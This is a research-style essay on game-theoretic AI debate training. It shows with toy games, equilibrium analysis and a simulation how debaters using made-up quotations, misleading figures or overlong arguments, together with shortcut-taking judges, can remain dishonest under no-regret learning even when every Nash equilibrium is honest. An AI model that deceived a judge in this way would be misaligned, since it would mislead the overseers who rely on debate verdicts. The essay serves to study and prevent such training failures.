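A game can have only honest Nash equilibria and still have a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in which every round is dishonest. Two small games show how. Low swap regret would remove the dishonesty in the first game but not in the second.

### Matching conventions

Suppose two debaters can each lay out an argument in one of two ways, convention A or convention B, and the judge can compare the arguments only if the conventions match. A match is worth 1 to each debater on average, and a mismatch ends in a draw that pays neither of them anything. Each convention also has a dishonest variant, A− or B−, in which the debater overstates its evidence. The variant matches just as well but costs the debater $e$, say because a lie detector sometimes catches it. The payoffs come from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, who state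 the game without any story about debate:

| Debater's strategy | Opponent uses A or A− | Opponent uses B or B− |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A− | 1 − e | −e |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| B− | −e | 1 − e |

A dishonest variant earns $e$ less than its honest counterpart whatever the opponent does, so it is strictly dominated and appears in no Nash equilibrium. In the three Nash equilibria, both debaters use A, both use B, or each chooses A or B with equal probability.

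Suppose the debaters play (A−, A−) half the time and (B−, B−) the other half. Their conventions always match, so each earns $1-e$. A debater who always played A instead would match only half the time and earn 1/2, and the same is true of B. Always playing A− or B− would earn even less. No fixed switch does better as long as $e \le 1/2$, so this is a CCE with a dishonest weight of 1. At $e = 0.2$, each debater earns 0.8 but would earn only 0.5 by switching to constant honest play.

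It is not a correlated equilibrium (CE). A debater told to play A− knows that the opponent is also using convention A, so the debater would gain $e$ by switching to A. Replacing A− with A and B− with B throughout the run gains $e$ per round, which is the debater's swap regret.

The blog post *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* works through the case $e = 1/3$, with all payoffs tripled. It describes each instruction as a sealed envelope that the player must either open and obey or leave shut. In this game, the envelope contains a convention and an order to lie. The debater opens it and obeys because it gains more from knowing the convention than it loses by lying.

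More conventions make the problem worse. With ten equally common conventions, a debater that always used the same one would match a tenth of the time, and the dishonest CCE would survive up to $e = 0.9$.

Raising the penalty $e$ reduces dishonesty only slowly. If a debater is dishonest in a share $w$ of rounds, it earns at most $1 - ew$, while either A or B would earn it at least 1/2. In a CCE, $w$ is therefore at most $1/(2e)$. But the two debaters can be dishonest in different rounds, so for $e \ge 1$ the dishonest weight can reach $1/e$. A penalty of 5, five times the value of a match, still permits dishonesty in 20% of rounds with no regret.

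Training only one debater to low swap regret is not enough either, because it makes only that debater honest. Suppose debater 1 always uses the honest variant, debater 2 always uses the dishonest one, and both use the same convention, A half the time and B the other half. Then debater 1 has no swap regret and debater 2 has no external regret for $e \le 1/2$.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct no-regret algorithms whose play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) made up entirely of strictly dominated outcomes. They find that the problem persists under recent refinements of CCE.

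This example's weakness is that neither debater gains anything when the other lies, whereas in a working debate an honest debater would expose the lie. Suppose honesty against a dishonest opponent transfers $g$ from the liar to the honest debater. A switch to A or B then earns $1/2 + g$, and the CCE survives only if $e + g \le 1/2$. With a margin of $e = 0.2$, dishonest play still survives penalties up to $g = 0.3$, because the debaters lose too much when they stop coordinating.

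### A circle of tricks and shortcuts

The first game relied heavily on domination, since each lie had an honest replacement that was always better. The second game has no dominated strategies. It is an illustration built on a three-by-three game from Shapley. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* used that game to show that fictitious play can circle an equilibrium forever.

The players are a debater and a judge, both in training. The debater has three tricks: a made-up quotation (1), a misleading figure (2) and an argument too long to follow (3). The judge has three shortcuts: recompute the figures (1), reject anything long (2) and look up the quotations (3). With each shortcut, the judge catches one trick and is fooled by another. A player earns 1 if the number of its choice is one below the other player's, counting 3 as one below 1, and 0 otherwise. When the numbers are equal, the debate ends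 without a verdict and neither player earns anything.

Each player also has an honest option, which for the judge means full verification. An honest player gets a payoff of $c$ whatever the other player does, and a player who uses a trick or shortcut against an honest player gets 0. Each cell lists the debater's payoff, then the judge's.

| | Shortcut 1 | Shortcut 2 | Shortcut 3 | Full verification |
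|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trick 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, c |
| **Trick 2** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, c |
| **Trick 3** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, c |
| **Honest argument** | c, 0 | c, 0 | c, 0 | c, c |

If $c$ is below 1/3, there is a dishonest Nash equilibrium in which the debater picks a trick at random and the judge picks a shortcut at random. Each wins a third of the time, which is better than playing honestly.

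If $c$ is above 1/3, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to be honest. Suppose the debater uses trick 1 with positive probability. Trick 1 must earn at least $c$, and it wins only against shortcut 2, so the judge must use shortcut 2 with probability at least $c$. Shortcut 2 must also earn at least $c$, and it wins only against trick 3, so the debater must use trick 3 with probability at least $c$. The same reasoning applies to shortcut 1, then trick 2, then shortcut 3, and then trick 1 again. All three tricks therefore have probability at least $c$, which is impossible because $3c > 1$. Starting from any other trick or shortcut gives the same cycle, so both players must be honest. This is an equilibrium because a player who deviates alone earns nothing.

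Yet dishonest play survives up to $c = 1/2$ in the distribution that gives equal weight to the six pairs in which the numbers differ. Exactly one player wins in each pair, and each player earns 1/2 on average. If the debater is told to play trick 1, the judge is equally likely to be using shortcut 2 or shortcut 3. Tricks 1 and 2 would each win half the time, trick 3 would never win, and honesty would earn $c$. The debater therefore can't gain by disobeying when $c \le 1/2$, and by symmetry the same holds for every other instruction to either player. The distribution is therefore a CE, and hence a CCE.

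When $c > 1/2$, every CCE is honest. Each player can guarantee $c$ by playing honestly, so in a CCE their payoffs must total at least $2c$. Two dishonest players together earn at most 1, and an honest and a dishonest player together earn $c$. Both totals are below $2c$, so the average total can reach $2c$ only if both players are always honest. The same comparison of totals also gives a certificate that can rule out dishonest equilibria in larger games. Just above the threshold, small regrets still allow frequent dishonesty. At $c = 0.52$, a regret of 0.01 for each player allows tricks and shortcuts in half of all rounds.

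Now set $c$ to 0.38, between the two thresholds:

| How debater and judge play | Average payoff to each | Best fixed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Both always honest | 0.38 | 0 |
| Random trick, random shortcut, chosen independently | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| The six unequal pairs, equally often | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The last two rows have the same marginals and differ only in how often the players choose the same number, which happens a third of the time when they choose independently and never in the six pairs. Avoiding those wasted rounds raises each player's payoff by 0.17, enough that dishonest play goes from doing worse than honesty to beating it by 0.12.

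If the debater and the judge take turns playing best replies, they produce exactly these pairs. Starting from trick 1 against shortcut 2, where the debater wins, the judge's best reply is shortcut 3. The debater's best reply to that is trick 2, and so on through all six pairs and back to the start. This would look like an ordinary arms race, with the judge catching the latest trick and the debater finding a new one.

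The two thresholds come from the game without the honest options, where the only Nash equilibrium is completely mixed and has a payoff of 1/3, while the correlated play has a payoff of 1/2. By Moulin and Vial's theorem, this improvement is possible only because the game isn't strategically zero-sum. An honest option's value of 0.38 is between these payoffs, high enough to eliminate the dishonest Nash equilibrium but too low to disrupt the correlated play.

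Low swap regret doesn't rule out dishonest play here. Every trick is the best reply to some shortcut, so no trick is dominated, and consistently replacing any trick with another strategy would not have earned more.

*Equilibrium payoffs in finite games* (Lehrer, Solan and Viossat, 2009) proves a much more general result. The construction gives each player in any two-player game three extra strategies arranged in the same kind of circle, with the original strategies as a safe fallback. The Nash equilibria are unchanged, but the enlarged game gains a CE that puts weight 1/6 on each unequal pair of the new strategies. Adding such blocks can make the set of CE payoffs fill any polygon that contains the Nash payoffs. Even if the original game were a debate protocol whose Nash equilibria were proven honest, that proof would not limit the payoffs from correlated play once the players had other strategies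 available.

The CE in the trick game is more fragile than the CCE because it requires a tie to pay no more than a loss. If a tie pays each player a small amount $t$, the debater told to play trick 1 does better with trick 2, which ties where trick 1 wins and wins where trick 1 loses. After averaging over the symmetries of the game, any CE that includes tricks would need tied pairs to be as common as each kind of unequal pair. Dishonest play would then earn at most $(1+t)/3$, which is below 0.38 for any $t$ under 0.14. At $t = 0.05$, for example, every CE is therefore honest, while the six pairs remain a CCE by a clear margin. If a tie instead pays both players less than a loss, following instructions is strictly better than switching. Lehrer and colleagues show that examples of this kind still hold after small changes to all the payoffs.

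### What the assumptions stand for

For the judge, $c$ is the payoff from verifying everything. A judge that does this always gives the right verdict, so it earns 1 minus the cost of verification, which is 0.62 here. Reducing that cost below 0.5 would raise the judge's $c$ above the upper threshold. For the debater, $c$ is what remains of an honest argument's reward after any length or KL penalty. A constant payoff is harder to defend for the debater than for the judge, because it implies that honest arguments earn the same reward from a careful judge as from a careless one.

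The circle depends on both players continuing to adapt. A frozen judge stuck on shortcut 2 would lose to trick 1 every time. Kenton and colleagues used a frozen judge and saw recognisable tricks and shortcuts. In some of their runs, the judge's evaluation was superficial and echoed Alice's reasoning, and Bob relied mostly on bluffs. We don't know whether such tricks and shortcuts would form a circle if the judge were trained too. There need not be exactly three, but they must be varied enough that no single shortcut works against every trick.

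A shortcut also earns nothing against an honest argument, which is odd because a judge that accepts an honest argument without verifying it is usually right. Suppose the shortcut earns $s$ instead. If $s$ is below $c$, the only Nash equilibrium is still the fully honest one. If $s$ is above $c$, the judge no longer does best by verifying everything, but it can pick shortcuts at random. Each trick then wins only a third of the time, so the debater does better by being honest, and one can show that no Nash equilibrium contains a trick. The six dishonest pairs remain a CE in both cases.

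Easy wins for the judge on honest arguments can even make tricks harder to eliminate, because they offset what the judge loses to tricks. When $s$ exceeds $c$, a CCE can contain tricks for any $c$ up to 2/3. For example, suppose $c = 0.6$, $s = 0.9$, and the judge always uses shortcuts. The debater is honest in 40% of rounds and otherwise plays tricks, which win 60% of the time, with the judge catching the rest. The debater averages 0.6. The judge gets 0.9 in the honest rounds and 0.4 in the others, which also averages 0.6. Neither can do better with a fixed strategy, provided all tricks and shortcuts are equally common.

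The least realistic assumption is the tie, because a judge that recomputes the figures but overlooks a made-up quotation would normally be fooled rather than left without a verdict. If the debater instead wins with every trick the judge doesn't catch, the payoffs of tricks against shortcuts always add up to 1, and at $c = 0.38$ the only Nash equilibrium is still honest. The judge would use a shortcut only if that shortcut caught a trick at least 38% of the time, so it could use at most two of the three. Those shortcuts would miss at least one trick, and the debater would abandon the tricks they catch. The shortcuts would then catch nothing, so the judge would go back to full verification and the debater to honesty.

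A dishonest CCE survives even this change, in a weaker form. In half the rounds, the debater is honest and the judge verifies. In the other half, the debater uses tricks and the judge uses shortcuts, with each trick and each shortcut equally common, and the judge catches the trick 38% of the time. The debater averages 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.5. Constant honesty would earn it 0.38, and any single trick only 0.33, because tricks earn nothing when the judge verifies. The judge averages 0.38, the same as constant verification would earn, while a single shortcut would earn about 0.17. Neither player therefore has any regret. The same construction works with tricks in up to 89% of the rounds.

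Low swap regret does help here. The debater could keep its honest rounds and replace every trick with trick 1. It would then win two thirds of the dishonest rounds instead of 62%. The same comparison rules out every CE that contains tricks or shortcuts. The CCE result therefore holds without the unrealistic tie, but the failure of swap regret depends on it.

### High profits without a cartel

Economists found the same gap between Nash equilibrium and low regret when studying price competition. In the Bertrand model, the firm with the lowest price gets all the customers, and firms that tie share them. Any firm can profitably undercut a rival whose price is well above cost, so even two firms make almost no profit in a Nash equilibrium. In the Cournot model, firms choose quantities instead and make some profit.

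Nadav and Piliouras (2010), in *No regret learning in oligopolies*, studied markets assuming only that the firms have no regret. Under natural assumptions, the market in the Cournot model still converges to its unique Nash equilibrium, but in the Bertrand model a wide range of positive profits can persist.

Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, give a construction that is easy to follow when costs are zero and customers buy the same amount at any price up to 1. Both firms always charge the same price, but that price varies at random. It is at least $p$ with probability $B/p$, for every $p$ between some floor $B$ and 1. A firm that always charged $p$ instead would get the customers only when its rival's price was higher, so it would earn at most $p \times B/p = B$. By following the pattern, it earns half the average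 price:

$$\tfrac12\,B\left(1 + \ln\tfrac1B\right).$$

This is at least $B$ as long as $B$ is no more than about 0.37. At that limit, the average price is 0.74 and each firm earns 0.37, although the Nash profit is zero. A firm told to charge 0.9 would earn more by charging 0.89 in that round. But external regret only compares its profit with what it would earn by charging the same price in every round, and if it always charged 0.89, it would sell nothing whenever its rival's price was lower.

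Debaters with matching conventions face the same difficulty, because the profitable deviation requires reacting to the instruction. Stronger learning also removes the gap in the price game. Ligett and Piliouras note in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* that two Bertrand firms have a single CE, with zero profit. Maiti and colleagues let prices move in small steps and show that each firm's profit in a CE is at most about one step times demand. They also prove that two firms with equal costs can each keep at least 3.4% of a monopolist's profit in a CCE, however demand falls with price. In their numerical examples, the best CCE gives about 37%.

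Maiti and colleagues also consider markets in which only some firms have low swap regret. In a market with two firms, prices may not come down if one has low swap regret and the other has only low external regret. When three or more firms have equal costs, two with low swap regret are always enough to bring prices down.

Possible profits shrink quickly as firms are added, even if all the firms have only low external regret. In the construction above, $n$ firms share the customers, and the largest workable $B$ falls by a factor of 2.7 with each additional firm. With five firms, the most each could earn is less than 2% of the monopoly profit. This effect depends on splitting the customers more ways. In the game of matching conventions, every debater gets the full value of a match, so adding debaters who all have to match would not weaken the habit.

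Maiti and colleagues warn that their theorem shows only that some no-regret learners can sustain high prices, and that predicting what a given learner will do requires assumptions about how it explores and updates. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves that one important class, the mean-based algorithms, reliably reaches the Nash equilibrium in Bertrand competition. These algorithms rarely choose an option whose average past payoff is clearly below the best option's.

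## What particular learning algorithms reach

If we know only that the players have low regret, we can't narrow down their average play any further than the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). Monnot and Piliouras prove in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* that for every CCE of a finite game, there are no-regret learning algorithms whose average play converges to it.

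Their rules have the players repeatedly play through a fixed list of strategy combinations, in which each combination appears as often as the CCE requires. If anyone departs from the list, the others switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. The definition of a CCE keeps regret low while everyone follows the list, and the no-regret algorithm keeps it low after a departure. Two debaters following these rules could use the dishonest conventions of the first small game forever.

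The same paper also constructs rules that have low regret against any opponent but settle on an approximate Nash equilibrium when everyone uses them. The players try every combination of strategies, tell each other their payoffs through coded moves, compute an equilibrium and play it. The preparation takes exponentially long, and Monnot and Piliouras call the algorithm "somewhat unnatural". The scripts are no more natural, and a developer who trains debaters picks a generic update rule without one, so the useful results are about standard rules.

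### Replies to the average of the past

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a large class of no-regret rules ends up behaving like fictitious play, in which each player gives the best reply to the opponent's average past play. Their result uses the continuous-time version. If $x(t)$ is the pair of average strategies so far and $BR(x)$ the best replies to them, then

$$\dot x(t) \in \frac{1}{t}\big(BR(x(t)) - x(t)\big).$$

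Unlike the round-by-round version, the continuous-time process has no regret in the long run. Playing a strategy with positive regret reduces the regret for that strategy. In continuous time, the strategy being played stays the one with the largest regret, so the largest regret falls in proportion to $1/t$. In discrete rounds, another strategy can overtake it between one round and the next, which is how the two players who kept missing each other continued to have regret.

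The class consists mainly of rules that only play strategies with positive regret. Regret matching, for example, plays each strategy with probability proportional to its regret. Suppose a player's largest regret is $\varepsilon$. A strategy with positive regret would have earned more than the player's average, and no strategy would have earned more than $\varepsilon$ above that average. So every strategy the rule may play would have earned within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply to the opponent's past play. As regret vanishes, the player's moves become almost exact best replies.

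By the theorem, the players' average strategies almost surely approach a set around which continuous fictitious play can travel, given arbitrarily small nudges. This set can be a single equilibrium or a cycle. The theorem also covers exponential weights, a close relative of multiplicative weights, if the step size shrinks suitably over time. It applies to two-player games and extends to polymatrix games, but Viossat and Zapechelnyuk leave general games with three or more players open, so it does not cover two debaters and a trained judge.

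### Dominated lies die out

In the first small game, the dishonest variant A− always earns $e$ less than A, so its regret is always $e$ lower. Once a debater's largest regret is below $e$, the regret for A− is negative, and a rule in this class never plays A− again. The same is true of B−, so these rules don't end up at the fully dishonest CCE.

Multiplicative weights removes the lies even more directly. Each round multiplies the ratio of A−'s weight to A's by $(1-\eta)^e$, whatever the opponent does. If the two start with equal weight, then with $e = 0.2$ on the scaled payoffs and a step size of $\eta = 0.01$, A− has 0.24% of A's weight after 3,000 rounds. At $e = 0.01$, the same reduction takes 60,000 rounds, so lies that lower the payoff only slightly can survive a finite training run.

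Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, prove that dominated strategies die out under a broad family of rules that add up each strategy's past payoffs and favour the highest totals. The result holds even if different players use different rules in the family, and it extends to strategies that become dominated only after others have died out. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) shows that dominated strategies also die out when players observe their payoffs with random noise.

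These results assume the learner gets an estimate of what the honest variant would have earned. A debater trained only on arguments it has sampled gets no such estimate if it never samples the honest variant.

### The cycle of tricks and shortcuts

The last argument can't remove the tricks of the second small game, because none of them is dominated. Best replies cycle through its six unequal pairs, as described earlier:

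| Phase | Trick | Shortcut | Winner | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Debater | Judge |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Judge | Debater |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Judge | Debater |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Debater | Judge |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | Judge | Debater |

A player switches only when the opponent's new behaviour outweighs its old behaviour in the average, so each phase lasts longer than the one before. Suppose every phase shrinks the weight of everything before it by the same factor $L$. At the end of phase 1, the judge is about to change from shortcut 2, which catches trick 3, to shortcut 3, which catches trick 1, so tricks 1 and 3 must be equally common in the debater's past.

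Going back from that moment, the debater used tricks 1, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, one per phase. The phases have relative weights $1, L, L^2, \dots, L^5$, and earlier circuits repeat the same proportions. Setting the weights of tricks 1 and 3 equal gives

$$1 + L^5 = L + L^2.$$

Dividing by $1 - L$ turns this into

$$L^4 + L^3 + L^2 = 1,$$

so $L \approx 0.682$. Each phase lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, and a full circuit multiplies the length of the history by about 9.9.

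The judge's best available payoff is the share of the most common trick in the debater's past. At the switch, that share is

$$\frac{L + L^2}{1 + L + L^2 + L^3 + L^4 + L^5} \approx 0.406.$$

The debater keeps using trick 1 for one more phase, which raises the share to $0.406L + (1-L) \approx 0.594$. It then switches to trick 2, and the share falls back to 0.406. The debater's best payoff follows the same pattern, offset by one phase, so the share and the payoff always add up to 1.

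With $c = 0.38$, honesty is never the best reply on this cycle. It comes closest at the switches, where it earns about 0.026 less than the best reply. Play can also stay dishonest when the players' histories include some honest rounds. If honest rounds make up a share $h$ of each player's history and the rest follows the cycle, the best trick or shortcut earns at least $0.406(1-h)$, which exceeds 0.38 as long as $h$ is below about 6%. The players then add no new honest rounds, so $h$ shrinks towards zero.

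The calculation adds a third threshold to the two from the equilibrium analysis:

| Value of honesty $c$ | Can a Nash equilibrium be dishonest? | Fictitious play that starts on the cycle | Can a CCE be dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.333 | Yes | Stays dishonest | Yes |
| 0.333 to 0.406 | No | Stays dishonest | Yes |
| 0.406 to 0.5 | No | Leaves the cycle | Yes |
| Above 0.5 | No | Leaves the cycle | No |

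The second row is the worrying case, because a standard learning process can be dishonest forever even when every Nash equilibrium is proven to be honest. In the third row, looking only at the CCEs would be too pessimistic about this process.

The second row exists because each player's payoff in the cycle is always above the 1/3 it would get by mixing tricks or shortcuts at random. Cycles in other games may not have such high payoffs. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) finds that in Shapley's game and its variants, payoffs are usually above the Nash equilibrium payoff in some parts of the cycle and below it in others, and that in some games the average payoff from fictitious play is typically lower than the equilibrium payoff. A modest reward for honesty would break a cycle more easily if its payoffs were low.

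The cycle also has swap regret. When the debater is about to change tricks, its average payoff is 0.406, but replacing each trick it used with the next one in the cycle would have averaged 0.594. An algorithm with low swap regret couldn't keep following this cycle, although it could still reach the equal mixture of the six pairs, which is a CE.

### A simulation to run at home

A short program is enough to check this:

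1. Keep a count of how often each player has used each strategy. Start with one use of trick 1 and one of shortcut 2.
2. In each round, score every trick by the share of past rounds in which the judge used the shortcut that it beats. Score every shortcut by the share of past rounds in which the debater used the trick that it catches. Honest argument and full verification both score $c$.
3. Let each player use its highest-scoring strategy, taking the lower number in a tie, and update the counts.

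At $c = 0.38$, neither player is ever honest. The phases that start in rounds 38, 61, 96, 148 and 225 last 23, 35, 52, 77 and 114 rounds, and the ratio of each phase's length to the previous one's approaches 1.47. At $c = 0.42$, the debater first argues honestly in round 94, the honest spells get longer, and both players are always honest from round 371 on.

The starting point matters just as much. If the counts start with one use of every trick and every shortcut, the best of them scores only 1/3, so at $c = 0.38$ both players are honest from the first round. More generally, both players turn honest at once and stay honest if neither has used any single trick or shortcut in more than 38% of past rounds. A debater that starts out relying on one trick is therefore more dangerous here than one that lies just as often but varies its tricks.

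The program can also test the assumption that a trick and a shortcut with the same number end in a draw with zero payoff. If the debater instead wins with every trick that the judge doesn't catch, with $c = 0.38$ and the original start unchanged, the cycle breaks down. The judge chooses full verification more and more often, tricks lose their value, and both players become permanently honest within about 400 rounds. A dishonest CCE still exists in this version, as the earlier construction showed, but fictitious play doesn't stay dishonest from this start. The danger therefore depends on debates that both the debater and the judge effectively lose.

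### Gradient ascent

Neural networks learn by gradient methods, and recent work shows that the simplest of these does better than low external regret. Projected gradient ascent moves a player's strategy probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, then returns to the nearest valid probabilities. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, show that its average play also has no regret against two other kinds of substitution:

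- Choose a group of strategies, and replace each of them with an even mixture of all the strategies outside the group.
- Arrange some strategies in a circle, and replace each with an even mixture of its two neighbours. With only two strategies in the circle, they simply trade places.

A joint distribution that passes all these tests is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium. Every CE passes them, and every distribution that passes them is a CCE.

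Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*. They define proximal regret, which compares a player's strategies with nearby ones that do better on an additional loss function, whatever that function is. It lies strictly between external and swap regret. They prove that unmodified gradient descent keeps total proximal regret over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt{T}$ against any opponent, and extend the result to mirror descent, which uses a different measure of distance between strategies.

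The trading test alone rules out the fully dishonest CCE of the first small game. Each debater there uses A− half the time and never uses A, so trading the two gains $e/2$. More generally, a debater in a semicoarse equilibrium can't use A− more often than A, or B− more often than B, so it is dishonest at most half the time. This guarantee is weaker than the one for multiplicative weights because projected gradient ascent doesn't record how far a strategy has fallen behind once its probability reaches zero. A dominated strategy can therefore regain probability for a while if its payoff improves. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also note that the continuous-time version need not eliminate dominated strategies.

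The new tests don't help with the second game. The equal mixture of the six pairs passes them because it is a CE. It still passes when draws are worth 0.05, although every CE is then honest. The gain from replacing each trick with the next one around the circle rules out dishonest CEs, but projected gradient ascent protects only against symmetric substitutions. These move each trick forward and backward equally often, and moving backward loses far more than moving forward gains.

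For the price competition in the previous section, Ahunbay and Bichler prove that every outcome in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if at least two firms share the lowest cost and profit is strictly concave in price. If profit is only weakly concave, the proof needs three such firms. The earlier example has two firms and constant demand, so it narrowly misses both conditions. For an equivalent auction, they compute a semicoarse equilibrium that is far from the Nash equilibrium and that disappears when the spacing of the allowed bids is changed.

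Adding copies of a strategy can change which distributions are semicoarse, but not which are CEs or CCEs. A language model can phrase the same argument in many ways, so its results could depend on how many phrasings each argument has. The theorems are about gradient ascent on the probabilities of whole strategies, not on the weights of a neural network.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic mirror descent updates as if the next round's payoffs will resemble the last round's. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if both players use it with a small enough constant step size for long enough, either play comes within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium in at least one round, or the average play is a strong CCE. In a strong CCE, switching to any fixed strategy makes a player strictly worse off, here by an amount that depends on $\varepsilon$.

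The proof starts from a regret bound with a negative term that grows with the movement of the player's own strategy. If play never comes near a Nash equilibrium, the strategies have to keep moving. Since each player's movement is linked to the other's, both total regrets then fall steadily below zero. The proof requires the regulariser, the function that sets how strongly the algorithm resists changing its strategy, to be smooth, which excludes the one used in multiplicative weights. The link can also fail when there is a third player. If that player's payoff doesn't depend on the others, its early mistakes can leave its total regret positive however much the others move.

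Their example is close to the second small game with the honest options removed. After 1,000 rounds of optimistic gradient descent, six of the nine strategy pairs each have 16% to 18% of the weight, and the others each have less than 1%. The players' average payoffs are 0.48 and 0.50, while their best fixed strategies would have earned 0.33 and 0.34. At the Nash equilibrium, their payoffs would total 0.58.

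In the second game at $c = 0.38$, both players must sometimes be dishonest in a strong CCE, because a player that is always honest loses nothing by "switching" to constant honesty. The theorem therefore leaves two possibilities, a visit to near-honest play or an average that includes dishonesty by both players, and it doesn't determine which one to expect. In games with several honest strategies, players can obtain a strong CCE without lying by coordinating on those strategies, as the drivers do with their traffic light.

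### Which outcomes are stable

If honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which each player has a single best reply, play that comes close to it can stay there. In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove that under continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader, the family of algorithms that contains multiplicative weights, a Nash equilibrium can be both stable and attracting only if it is strict. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are both stable and attracting. In the second game, the payoff of a player who is alone in abandoning honesty falls from $c$ to 0, so the honest equilibrium is strict, and play that comes close enough to it stays close.

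The main step of the proof shows that these rules preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoffs. A set of starting points can change shape in that space but can't lose volume, so it can't contract onto an equilibrium that uses every strategy. The argument then extends to equilibria that mix only some of the strategies.

In some debate protocols, honest play requires randomising, for example when a judge checks a random step of each argument. An equilibrium with randomised play isn't strict, so under these learning rules, play that starts near it won't converge to it, even if the players' payoffs are exactly opposed and their average play converges to equilibrium.

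Boone and Mertikopoulos, in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, ask the same question about groups of strategies. They prove that, given a set of pure strategies for each player, play that starts nearby settles within these sets if and only if the sets are closed under better replies, meaning that a player who leaves them always gets a lower payoff. Their result covers round-by-round learning, optimistic updates, and players who see only their own payoffs. Rules based on multiplicative weights converge at a geometric rate, and rules based on projection converge in finitely many rounds.

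In the second game, only the honest pair and the game as a whole are closed in this sense. The block of all tricks and shortcuts isn't closed, because a player who has just lost or drawn would do better by being honest. The criterion doesn't test for the cycle, which uses only some combinations from the block, in a particular order. A designer who relied on it might therefore wrongly conclude that honesty is the only stable outcome.

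Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that a cycle is stable under continuous fictitious play if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. A cycle is stable in this sense if it attracts play from a whole region of starting points, however small. At $c = 0.38$, the cycle of tricks and shortcuts therefore also attracts replicator learners from some starting points. Honesty adds 0.38 per round to its running total, while the best trick averages at least 0.406, so the probability of honesty keeps shrinking.

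Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a simpler condition that depends only on which outcomes each player prefers, not on the sizes of the payoffs. A cycle is always stable if no player can leave it without losing something. Shapley's original game meets this condition, but with an honest option added it no longer does, because the loser in each pair can leave and earn $c$. Stability then depends on how large $c$ is. They give a polynomial-time test for any proposed cycle, but the designer still has to know which cycle to test.

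## From the average of a training run to the model that is deployed

The guarantees so far describe the average play over a whole training run, which the review *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls the empirical distribution of play. But a developer deploys a single model, and the policies at any one training step need not resemble that average.

A developer who has saved copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training could deploy the last checkpoint, one drawn at random, or a player's averaged policy $\bar x = \frac1T\sum_t x^t$, where $x^t$ is the player's policy at step $t$. The table covers the case where both players have low regret and honesty wins by a clear margin in the opposed game.

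| What the developer deploys | Exactly opposed rewards | General-sum rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Both players from the same random step | On average, the same play as in training, so mostly honest | On average, the same play as in training, which may be dishonest |
| Each player from its own random step | On average, close to a Nash equilibrium | Each player lies as often as in training, and the pair may not be in equilibrium |
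| One player's averaged policy, facing new opponents | Earns at least the game's value minus both regrets | Lies as often as in training, with no lower bound on its reward |

### The last checkpoint

Low average regret can't constrain the last checkpoint because one round hardly affects the average. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a debater that has been honest for a million rounds could lie throughout the next round and raise its average regret by at most about a millionth.

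Standard algorithms can also fail here, even without a contrived example. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, note that mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader can cycle or behave chaotically even in simple zero-sum games, although their averages converge. As the earlier stability results showed, only a strict honest equilibrium is safe from this.

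Some algorithms make the last policy converge in zero-sum games. A penalty that keeps policies near a reference, such as the KL penalty, can achieve this, but it introduces the bias described earlier. Cai and colleagues give another method that works with any algorithm whose average policy converges. At each step, the players use the running average of the policies the original algorithm has produced, so the last policy they use is the average. Since payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, each player can work out from two successive averages what the original algorithm would have observed, and give it that feedback. In a general-sum game, this method yields only each player's separate average, and the two averages need not form an equilibrium.

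These methods are slower when a player sees only the reward for what it did, which is the usual situation in language-model training. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that if players can't see each other's actions, the last policies' distance from equilibrium after $T$ rounds can shrink no faster than $T^{-1/4}$ in root mean square, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for the averages. Leaving constants aside, reaching a distance of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds instead of 10,000. This is because once one player is close to its equilibrium strategy, the other's options all earn nearly the same, so the other player learns little about which is best. Fiegel and colleagues note that seeing the opponent's moves would restore the faster rate by letting players estimate the whole payoff table. Debaters do read each other's texts, but a table of all possible texts is too large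 to fill in.

Kenton and colleagues point out that it is hard to pick the best checkpoint by testing on the tasks debate is meant for, because those tasks have no known answers to measure accuracy against. The developer therefore has to rely on training to converge to a good model.

### Random checkpoints and averaged policies

The bound on dishonesty holds for a randomly drawn checkpoint, but only on average over the draw. If a debater lies in 1% of its answers over the run, at most one checkpoint in ten can lie in more than 10% of its own answers.

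The averaged policy protects better than a single checkpoint against opponents who probe for weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, each checkpoint might play only one move, with the three moves equally common over the run. No opponent can beat the average policy in expectation, but anyone who works out which checkpoint they face can beat that checkpoint every time. Users who can query a deployed model repeatedly are well placed to work this out.

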